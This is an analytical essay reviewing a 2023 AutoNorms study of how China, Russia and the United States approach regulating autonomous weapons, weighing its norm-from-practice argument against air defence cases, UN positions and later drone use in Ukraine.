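# The AutoNorms comparison of China, Russia and the United States on governing autonomous weapons

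## The article and its argument that weapons practice creates norms

Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. States have discussed rules for them at the United Nations since 2014 but have not adopted any binding ones. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in February 2023, Bode, Huelss and colleagues asked why the talks had stalled and what chance remained of global rules. To answer this, they studied the conduct of China, Russia and the United States, three of the largest developers of such weapons.

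Four of the five authors, Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze and Guangyu Qiao-Franco, worked at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark. The fifth, Tom Watts, was at Royal Holloway, University of London. The article belongs to AutoNorms, a project that Bode leads in Denmark with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. Ruigrok (2026) writes in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, an account written for the council, that the project studies how everyday military practice creates norms and covers Japan as well as China, Russia and the United States.

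The authors first argue that the way armed forces design and use weapons sets norms before any law does. They then argue that all three powers, for different reasons, resist meaningful regulation in a forum where any one of them can block it, and finally that a treaty is still possible if other states negotiate it elsewhere. The first argument makes the other two urgent, because practice continues to set norms while negotiations are stalled.

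### The weapons and the talks

The article uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's broad definition of AWS, under which any type of weapon can qualify, with or without AI. By this definition, AWS are not new. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, lists the Phalanx gun that defends warships, the Aegis naval combat system, the Patriot air defence system and loitering munitions of the Harpy class. Under defined conditions, all of them can pick and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

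Under narrower definitions, almost no weapons count as autonomous. Enemark told Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the British government used a definition requiring an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 book, treats weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. That is compatible with the ARI list, since a Phalanx, for example, selects its own targets but within limits that people set beforehand.

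The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and since 2017 they have formally been held in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Earlier groups of this kind did preparatory work for new international law, so supporters of a ban had some reason for hope. But the convention's bodies decide by consensus, which in effect gives every state a veto. By early 2023 the only tangible result was a set of 11 non-binding Guiding Principles, agreed in 2019. The principles mention human-machine interaction, and the experts have repeatedly agreed that people must retain some form of control over the use of force, but not how much.

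Bode and colleagues open with a case in which outsiders cannot tell how much control humans had over a weapon. In March 2021 a UN panel reported on the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target). According to the panel, as quoted in the article, such weapons were used to "hunt down" and "remotely engage" retreating forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar. Many news outlets called this the first battlefield use of killer robots. The head of STM, the manufacturer, replied that the Kargu-2 uses autonomy mainly for navigation and cannot select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button".

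The panel's wording fits either account, because a drone can hunt down a convoy by itself or with an operator watching the video feed, and the difference may be only a setting. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, had already noted that many of these weapons switch between modes. They could not establish how easily South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun could be switched to an autonomous mode. The 2023 article leaves the Kargu-2 question open, which seems right, but this is an awkward start for a theory about practice because the practice is mostly hidden.

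### From design choice to norm

The article defines a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate, in this case in the use of force, and a practice as a patterned action in a social context. It argues that practices can produce norms, and that this process begins when engineers design the weapons.

A weapon that selects its own targets needs a target profile, a set of sensor readings, such as weight, sound or radar signature, that it treats as a target. A narrow profile misses real threats that fly a little slower than expected or approach at an odd angle, while a wide one includes things that nobody meant to hit. Setting the width is a value judgement, even if it looks like technical tuning, because it means deciding how many wrong hits to risk in exchange for fewer misses. Choosing data sets raises the same problem, since unrepresentative data will skew what the software recognises.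 Both choices bear on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

Operating routines also involve assumptions about trust. In military jargon, operators are "in the loop" when they choose or approve each target, and "on the loop" when the machine proceeds by itself while they supervise and can veto. Decisions about how long supervisors have to veto and how much training they get rest on assumptions about how reliable the machine is.

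Armies then train crews on the system, upgrade it and export it, and other armies copy the routine. With repetition, a given level of human control comes to look normal, and eventually sufficient. Hardly any of this is debated in public, so no government has ever announced or defended the resulting norm.

This argument departs from the usual account in international relations. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states do, have mostly traced norms to open deliberation, in which campaigners persuade some states, those states persuade others, and eventually most accept the new standard. Bode and Huelss accept that this happens but think this account leaves out a second route. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right and are argued about in public, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation such as an army. Scholars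 conventionally assume that procedures carry out fundamental norms, but Bode and Huelss suggest that procedures can also change what those norms mean.

The article argues that people come to see a useful way of fighting as the right one. A country may first use a weapon because it efficiently spares its own soldiers, and later come to think that using it is the proper way to fight. The article's main example is US drone strikes, and it cites a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. The poll is weak evidence for the argument because it records approval but cannot show that years of drone use produced it.

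The article says that norms created by weapons practice are not customary international law. Customary law requires both dense state practice and a belief that the law demands or permits that practice, and the article finds neither for drones. Only a few states develop or deploy the most advanced forerunners of autonomous weapons. The claim that practice creates norms is therefore weaker than a claim about law, and easier to support.

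### Evidence from air defence and loitering munitions

The 2023 article does little empirical work of its own on this point and relies on a study of air defence by two of its authors. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems, from short-range guns to ballistic missile interceptors, that at least sixty states have operated. They worked from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry factsheets, think-tank reports, databases and the press, and followed each system through its upgrades. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly took around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts concluded that operators had moved over the decades from active control to passive supervision, and that their remaining job was both minimal and impossibly complex.

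The article acknowledges that its evidence is limited because many capabilities are secret, sellers may overstate or understate autonomy depending on the audience, and rules of engagement are opaque. A system may also have an automatic mode that its owner rarely switches on.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for judging whether an operator's control is real. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, be sufficiently aware of the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output. They then examined five shoot-downs: three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020) and two allied jets that US Patriot batteries hit during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

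The first of those jets was a British Tornado. The Patriot system classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and launched.

The crew did not understand the system well enough to doubt it. Its classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, so the target profile was wide. The US Army knew before the war that Patriot had trouble classifying tracks, but it treated this as a software problem that would be fixed and did not explain it to operators. The Army had also cut crew training as its confidence in the automatic mode grew. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision.

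The battery's crew also had poor awareness of the situation. British investigators listed among the causes that the battery was operating "autonomously", which here seems to mean apart from the wider air defence network. They also listed the state of the Tornado's identification equipment. An aircraft that failed to answer looked like an enemy, and the crew had little other information.

The operators had about a minute to question the output, and their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A person still decided to fire, so human control was formally intact, which is what worries Bode and Watts.

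Automation was, however, one of several causes on that list, and a working reply from the Tornado might have saved it even with every other weakness still in place. Researchers can study these five cases because disasters lead to inquiries, and Bode told Ruigrok that such crises often made people more willing to talk. Cases selected this way are good evidence of how control fails, but poor evidence of how often it does. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in that campaign hit friendly aircraft, but no comparable figures exist for the catalogue as a whole.

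The second study, Bode and Watts's (2023) *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, came out three months after the article. It catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired, and examined their use in Libya, in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war and in Ukraine. Its findings are less stark than those on air defence. Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as keeping a human in the loop, with an operator who authorises the strike, monitors it over a datalink and can call it off. Most therefore do not clearly meet the definition of AWS. The exception usually cited is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks air defences, but it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the weapons, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

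The article's concern about loitering munitions is that they move. An air defence battery guards a known place, mostly against missiles and aircraft, whereas a loitering munition can cover a wide area for a long time. Armed forces appear to have used some loitering munitions against people and in towns. The operator may then know less about where, when and whom the weapon will strike, and control could become "more nominal than meaningful". The article makes these claims tentatively, as its sources require.

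### Norm, habit or technical constraint

Even if control over some weapons has shrunk, a norm has formed only if people regard the reduced control as acceptable. Armies have many habits that nobody would defend as proper, and they tolerate some arrangements only because the alternatives are physically impossible.

Bode and Watts infer that states have implicitly accepted a weaker role for the operator, mainly because states have kept adding automation even though specialists in human-machine interaction have known about these problems for decades. But a technical constraint would also explain why states kept adding it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whom they cite throughout, holds that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly. A warship under missile attack may have to choose between an automatic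 gun and no defence at all. Bode and Watts reply that the "need" for speed is a self-fulfilling prophecy, with each demand for faster reactions justifying more automation. That may be true of the arms competition as a whole, but it does little to answer the problem facing the captain of a ship under attack.

The article has better evidence than persistence. Since 1987 US law has forbidden ballistic missile defences to use lethal force without an "affirmative human decision" at an appropriate level of authority, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley judges that the requirement has barely affected how the Army builds and runs such systems, and that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the console satisfies it. A legislature made this rule publicly, but its meaning came from routine practice, as the theory describes.

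In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a ban, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they target munitions, work in fairly controlled surroundings and allow an override. Bode and colleagues report that US delegates, who oppose a ban, have also cited Phalanx and Aegis as models of appropriate human-machine interaction. Since both sides of the dispute call the same arrangement acceptable, it is more than a habit. But their agreement covers only machines that shoot at incoming munitions, and neither side has thereby accepted the same level of control over a drone that looks for people.

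Some of the evidence suggests that practice can also strengthen human control. The US Army called the rate of friendly fire in 2003 unacceptable, and afterwards Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from Air Force controllers before engaging. Training changed little, but the military treated weak human control over engagements as a fault and tightened it, even though this made the system less useful against ballistic missiles. The loitering munition study urges states to "affirm, retain, and strengthen the current standard" of direct human assessment in real time. If that is the current standard, practice has been producing a norm in favour of control as well as one against it.

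Bode's later work accepts both routes to a norm. In a December 2023 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Bode named them "practice-based" and "public-deliberative" normativity. On this view, a government can sincerely endorse human control in Geneva while its air defence crews learn a much weaker version of it. In the interview with Ruigrok, Bode adds that norms which grow from practice are often implicit, and that not everyone need share them or find them right. Slavery was once a norm in this sense. Bode also describes supervisors who have as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a target, and doubts that they do more than rubber-stamp it. Norms and constraints are therefore not entirely separate, since an arrangement adopted out of necessity can become what everybody expects.

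That answer is reasonable, but if any routine that an army finds suitable counts as a procedural norm, such norms are easy to find, and finding one reveals little about what states will tolerate in a different weapon. The claim that matters for a treaty is the stronger one that decades of using Phalanx and Patriot have lowered the standard states will apply to the weapons they are building now. This is plausible, and the 1987 law shows how it could happen, but two catalogues of equipment and five disasters cannot establish it. Better evidence would be governments citing their existing weapons as the measure of acceptable control when they argue over new rules, as the US delegation has done with Phalanx and Aegis.

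## What China, Russia and the United States say in the UN talks

Governments argue about what counts as acceptable human control mainly in the expert group, through speeches and written working papers. Bode and colleagues base much of their comparison on these texts and on their own observations of meetings. The texts record each government's declared position, which other delegations can hold it to. They cannot show intent, since diplomats may support a treaty because they expect that nobody will ever negotiate it.

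Watching delegates can reveal a little that their governments' papers do not. The AutoNorms comparison reports, for example, that the Chinese delegation showed no clear sense of urgency about a binding treaty. But readers cannot check this impression, and the article does not explain the basis for it. The changes a government demands to a draft are probably better evidence than its papers or impressions of its delegates, because they show what it refuses to accept.

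### China: a ban that would cover very little

China is the only one of the three that supports a ban. In 2016 its delegates argued that existing law was not robust enough. They doubted that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which each state reviews the legality of its own new weapons, was sufficient. They proposed as a model the weapons convention's 1995 protocol, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. That protocol banned one narrow type of weapon in advance and did not restrict other military lasers, and China's proposal on autonomous weapons is similarly narrow.

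In a 2018 position paper, China listed five essential features of LAWS, the UN's term for the weapons under discussion. Suppose that a loitering munition searches an area, picks a target and dives onto it, while an operator watches and can call it back. It fares as follows:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive to kill. The munition does.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task. This is doubtful, because the operator is supervising even if he or she never steps in.
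- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The munition fails this test, since the operator can recall it.
- **Indiscriminate effects:** the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios, and targets". The munition attacks only what matches its target profile, so it fails again.
- **Evolution:** the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. A munition with fixed software does not.

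The munition clearly has only one of the five features. Without the recall function, it would be autonomous and unstoppable, but it would still fall outside the definition because it would have a target profile and fixed software. This would be true even if the profile described human beings. Since IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, a treaty on these terms would mostly prohibit weapons that no army could lawfully use, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop.

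In 2022 China submitted another working paper, which extended regulation to more systems but did not widen the ban. According to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Lieber Institute analysis by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, states would prohibit "unacceptable" systems and regulate acceptable ones to guarantee "appropriate" human involvement. A system still had to show all five traits at once to be unacceptable. But the munition that an operator can recall, which was not a LAWS by the 2018 definition, would now be regulated. How strict that regulation would be depends on what "appropriate" means. Mako thinks the word fits better with supervision by an operator who can intervene than with a requirement that a person approve every target.

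China also says it would negotiate a treaty only when "conditions are mature". *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper by Creutz (2026) from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, quotes this phrase from the 2022 paper. China means that states must first agree on working definitions and on the scope of regulation. Its own narrow definition is one of the obstacles to such an agreement, so China can keep the condition unmet by keeping that definition. It repeated the phrase at the UN in October 2025, and Mako had found no change in its position by March 2026.

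Bode and colleagues attribute China's support for a ban to its rivalry with the United States, since a ban could restrain a stronger rival. Chinese officials have warned that technologically advanced states could use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". Many Chinese analysts regard the United States as the leader in this technology, having watched Iraq's quick defeat in 1991 and the later American drone campaigns.

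The ban China supports would hardly restrain the United States, because it would not cover the weapons that American engineers are likely to build. China may have feared American weapons in 2016 and then narrowed its definition of the weapons to be banned as its own programmes advanced. The article's remark that China has become more ambivalent fits this reading, but the article does not show that the reading is right. Creutz offers a simpler explanation, that China's words and votes allow it to look like a responsible great power while it invests heavily in the same weapons. That explains why China would support a ban in public and define it so narrowly.

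In *“Autonomous weapons” as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play*, Bächle and Bareis (2022) studied Chinese and US strategy documents and position papers and concluded that both countries use differing and ambiguous definitions to serve national interests. China's five features are fairly precise, and most of the ambiguity is in what counts as appropriate involvement for everything else.

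### Russia: no new rules, and a veto over any discussion of them

Russia has opposed every kind of new measure, including political declarations and voluntary codes of conduct. Its delegates argue that IHL applies to all weapons and is therefore "sufficient". They also call the discussion "premature" and "speculative", because fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist and states have not agreed on how to define them.

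Russia endorses human control but insists that its "specific forms and methods" should be "left to the discretion of states". This makes the commitment almost impossible to breach, because each government decides what control means for the weapons it uses. Russia calls the weapons convention "an optimal forum" and treats the consensus rule as essential. Bode and colleagues expect Russia to stay out of any forum where it could not block proposals.

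The AutoNorms comparison also finds a contradiction in Russia's position. Russia wants to leave existing weapons with autonomous functions out of the debate, arguing that AWS are future weapons. Yet its experts regularly praise autonomy by citing experience with existing weapons, which they describe as more precise and effective. In a 2021 paper, Russia added that autonomy could protect civilians because machines are free of operators' errors and moral beliefs.

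Russia's delegates have accepted existing weapons as evidence of benefits but ruled them out as evidence of risks. This is unreasonable, even though a government can consistently believe that no fully autonomous weapon exists and that partly autonomous ones have worked well.

Nadibaidze, who co-wrote the article, thinks military interest doesn't fully explain Russia's position. The usual explanation is that Russia wants to modernise its forces with as few restrictions as possible. But most analysts place Russia behind the United States and China in military AI, which gives it a reason to want limits on both countries. So Nadibaidze went through Russian statements and recordings from the UN talks between 2014 and March 2022, looking for the beliefs behind them.

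Nadibaidze explains Russia's position by its leadership's view of the country as a great power. The leadership therefore believes that the world should have several centres of power, none of which dictates to the others, and that Russia should take part in global decisions as the equal of the other great powers. On this account, Russia objects to a shared standard of human control partly because other states would be setting it. Its delegates have warned against sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" ones according to the political preferences of one group of states. The consensus rule matters to Russia for the same reason, since it prevents other states from settling the question without Russia's agreement.

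Nadibaidze does not claim to have proved that identity causes the policy, and the statements could not prove it. A country that is behind may also oppose limits because it expects its rivals to cheat, or because it hopes autonomous weapons will make up for other weaknesses. Israel and India have also opposed new rules, so a country does not need a great-power identity to take this position. But identity helps explain why Russia rejects even a non-binding code of conduct, which is hard to explain by military interest alone. In May 2026, Creutz still described equal participation and a world of several powers as Russia's main concerns.

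Russia's position has barely changed since the article appeared. In November 2024, it explained its vote on a UN resolution by opposing "any artificial prohibitions" on developing and using autonomous weapons. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, it would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

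### The United States: a standard that Washington interprets for itself

The United States was one of the first countries to adopt a policy on these weapons, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Its definition of an AWS is the widest of the three and about as broad as the Red Cross's. It expressly covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the munition that falls outside China's 2018 definition counts as autonomous under the American one. The directive sets up a review process for AWS rather than banning them, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

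In a 2018 working paper, American diplomats called "appropriate" a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. US delegates have recommended weapons reviews to other states and offered the American process as a guide to what the expert group should discuss. Other governments can copy the procedure and the wording, but the United States decides what is appropriate for each of its own weapons, and outsiders would struggle to show that a decision was wrong. Bode and colleagues conclude that the United States is trying to shape the global debate without restricting how it develops its own weapons.

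A standard can vary with context and still set a minimum, such as a requirement that someone be able to stop every attack on people, but the American phrase sets none. There is a good argument for flexibility, since a single rule would be either too strict for a warship's missile defences or too lax for a drone that attacks people in a town.

The tone of US statements has also changed. In 2013, American delegates saw "value in discussing lethal fully autonomous weapons systems", as long as the talks left out the remotely piloted drones the United States was already using. By 2018 they were telling other states to encourage innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. They argued that greater accuracy would reduce harm to civilians and that autonomy could extend commanders' control of the battlefield.

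The article attributes this change to growing competition with China and Russia, and to the Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 Pentagon plan to preserve America's military lead through robotics, autonomy and AI. The timing fits, but the diplomats may also have believed what they said about civilians, and it is impossible to tell from their statements which motive mattered more.

The article cites only the 2012 version of the directive, although the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The revision kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and still did not prohibit AWS. It also required adherence to the department's ethical principles for AI and created a working group to support the reviews. That year the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Creutz takes the declaration as a sign that Washington was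 unwilling to accept a binding agreement.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days, but it had not published the update by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The dispatch relays a Washington Post investigation of the expert group's September session, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the draft text in a closed meeting on the last day. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deleted passages would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, and states to consider ethics when using them. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's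 report on the same investigation, stresses another deletion, a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

Several of these passages resembled provisions of the 2023 directive. The United States was therefore refusing to accept, even in a non-binding international text, rules much like those its own forces already had to follow. This supports the article's claim that Washington wants to keep control of the standard. It may also mean that the administration was planning to drop those rules at home, but that won't be clear until the new directive appears.

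The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that by November the United States was proposing five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. The United States also largely favoured leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with IHL, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a blog summary of Guardian reporting. That is close to what Russia has argued for years. In May, Creutz had thought it unclear whether the United States was moving towards Russia's position. Events in the autumn suggest that it was, though it still accepts the idea of international guidelines.

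### The American and Chinese understanding of November 2026

In the same month, the American and Chinese presidents appeared to agree on human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached an understanding at their meeting in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

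Bessent's own words were narrower. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", where SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. A loitering munition attacking one vehicle would hardly count as a major military action, and many autonomous weapons use no advanced AI. The word "involved" is also weak, because someone who only switches a weapon on is involved in what it does.

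Both news reports are based on what Bessent told CNBC. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The reports are therefore evidence of what one American official said the two leaders believed. In the UN talks, both governments had already endorsed some human role, and the dispute there is over how much human involvement to require and who decides.

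### The three positions compared

| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Need for new law** | Supports a treaty, but only after states agree on definitions and scope | None; existing law is sufficient | None; prefers non-binding guidelines |
| **Definition** | Very narrow: a system must have all five features before a ban applies | No agreed definition exists; existing weapons should stay out of the debate | Broad: any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once activated, including supervised ones |
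| **Human control** | "Appropriate" human involvement in every system that is not banned | Accepted in principle, but each state chooses the form | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with context |
| **Preferred forum** | The weapons convention, because the major powers belong to it | The weapons convention, provided that it keeps the consensus rule | The weapons convention for non-binding talks, alongside national policy and its own political declaration |
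| **Stated reasons** | Autonomous weapons could cause arms races and help stronger states to pursue hegemony | The debate is premature, and autonomy can reduce human error | Existing law already governs warfare, and autonomy can reduce harm to civilians |

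## What the three states build and use

Bode and colleagues also looked at the weapons, because diplomatic statements cannot show how much armed forces are leaving to machines. They relied on procurement plans, prototypes at exhibitions, manufacturers' claims and battlefield reports. Such sources rarely establish whether a weapon is an AWS, because that depends on whether a person chose the target, and a drone that selects its own targets can look exactly like one whose operator selects them. Kania (2020) wrote in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper, that the level of autonomy "cannot be readily assessed by appearance alone".

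Procurement plans show what a ministry wants, and many prototypes never enter service. Battlefield reports often come from one of the warring sides. Wreckage can be better evidence, since a drone without a radio has no way to receive an operator's approval to attack during flight. Ukrainian specialists were recovering such drones by late 2025, but the AutoNorms article had no similar evidence to draw on in early 2023.

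### The article's account of each state

China's defence policy papers predict "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI and automation shape how wars are fought and won. The article lists Chinese weapons suited to this kind of warfare, including three loitering munitions, the CH-901, WS-43 and CM-501. They can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets, but the article does not establish whether an operator must approve the attack. In 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that China had fielded a weapon that fully met its military's definition of an "AI weapon", one that finds and destroys targets automatically, and the article provides none either.

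The AutoNorms comparison's account of China's civilian policy is better supported. Plans such as Made in China 2025 and the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan promote technologies with obvious military uses, such as image recognition. Kania notes that the 2017 plan also called directly for AI in military command and equipment. Bode and colleagues suggest that this momentum may be impossible to stop even if Beijing sincerely wants a ban.

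The authors also see a possible restraint in the several sets of civilian AI principles and standards China has issued since 2019, partly to keep AI under human control, but they leave open whether the military will adopt similar limits. They found no public Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons systems, and Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

Russian leaders had presented AI as a way to make their forces more "mobile, modern, and efficient", and claimed to have used loitering munitions in Syria. The article argues that the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 contradicted Russia's claim to be on its way to leading in military AI. Russian forces struggled to operate drones efficiently. Two of the article's own authors, whom it refers to as observers, described Russia's use of AI and autonomy as "minimal" in a blog post less than six weeks into the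 invasion.

The article also cites the war in Ukraine to dispute Russia's claim that precise weapons protect civilians. On 14 July 2022, Kalibr cruise missiles struck the city of Vinnytsia, far from the front. Russia said it had hit a meeting of Ukrainian officers with "high-precision" weapons, but the attack hit a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. The strike shows that accuracy alone does not protect civilians, since an accurate missile will still kill them if its users aim it at them or at something close by. It is not evidence about autonomous weapons, because people choose where a Kalibr goes.

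The account of the United States is mostly about money and industry. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later set aside more than two billion dollars for its AI Next programme. Much of the expertise was in Silicon Valley, where some engineers did not want to work for the military. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Bode and colleagues judge that such protests did not fundamentally disrupt cooperation between the Pentagon and technology companies.

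Of the three accounts, the US one comes closest to describing operators at work, because it includes the US delegation's praise of Phalanx and Aegis. The article does not examine how the crews of those systems work.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine still needed a pilot in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones the Ukrainian government ordered that year definitely used AI guidance. The software took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

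Armies adopted this guidance mainly because of jamming. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by a Washington think tank, explains how it works in the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that at first cost about $300. An operator locks onto a target on the video feed. The software then follows the target by its contrast and movement and corrects the drone's course, even if jamming cuts the signal. The software cannot identify the type of vehicle it is following. Because a person has selected the target, a Molniya used this way is not an AWS. Russia does use the drone in large numbers, with about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone.

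The V2U, another Russian drone, carries a small commercial computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, with software trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. After Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the drone in June 2025, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called it a significant step "if these reports are true". According to CSIS, V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Without a communication link, the drone has no signal to jam, but an operator cannot approve or stop an attack. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone.

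That conclusion is reasonable, but one of the incidents CSIS cites is weaker evidence than it seems. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS interprets this as autonomous behavior, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven.

CSIS is more sceptical of Russian manufacturers' claims. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive loitering munition, says it has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought a person had probably steered the final approach. Another company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used them in combat.

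The best-documented case of a deadly attack without an operator is a strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the Molniya drones flew without operators. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. The computer in the drone that killed the civilians was unencrypted, so experts could read its code and see which kinds of target it was trained to attack.

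Investigators believe that a person programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, where the software picks the exact target, such as a propane tank. This drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The software therefore probably did not choose the people the drone killed.

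Whether this was an autonomous attack depends on what counts as the target. A person selected the petrol station, so if that was the target, the drone resembled a cruise missile that aims itself at the end of its flight. American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by matching images of the ground in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons. But the software selected the tank after launch, and nobody could have called off the attack when people were standing nearby. Because of that selection after launch, treating the tank as the target fits the definition of an AWS better.

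The evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Still, several independent details support the same conclusion, and the attack was not isolated. Three days earlier, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported many such drones over the city. Ukraine says Russia had been testing them there since May.

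The article's description of Russian use as minimal is therefore out of date. It may have been right for the first weeks of the invasion, but by late 2025 Russia was launching thousands of drones with machine vision, and by mid-2026 it was attacking a city with drones that no operator could contact. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, first appeared in combat with an AI module in June 2025. The evidence for weapons that search freely and choose their own targets is weaker.

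The AutoNorms comparison was also right that Russia was not becoming a general leader in AI. Russia still lags in the most advanced models and adapts foreign ones. But the comparison also predicted that the economic effects of the war would widen the gap between Russia's ambitions and its abilities, which did not happen in small drones. The Jetson computers cost a few hundred dollars, and CSIS found that American companies made more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, argues that Russia is becoming a leader in narrow military uses of AI while still lagging overall.

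Ukraine may have used an autonomous weapon first. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that in mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the government has not confirmed it. Wreckage could not easily show whether it is true, because a drone that attacks with its radio off still carries the radio, and the difference between autonomous and remotely controlled use may be only a setting, as with the Kargu-2.

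### American and Chinese programmes since 2023

The most visible American use of military AI is in software that recommends targets to people. Maven continued after Google left the project and grew into a targeting system supplied by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran that began in February. Maven is not itself a weapon, and according to Small Wars Journal, a person still makes the final decision to attack under current American procedure.

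The procedure does not show how carefully anyone checked each recommendation. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people may have been working in parallel. Human approval may become a formality here too, as Bode and Watts found in air defence. A treaty that covered only weapons that select targets would not cover software that recommends them.

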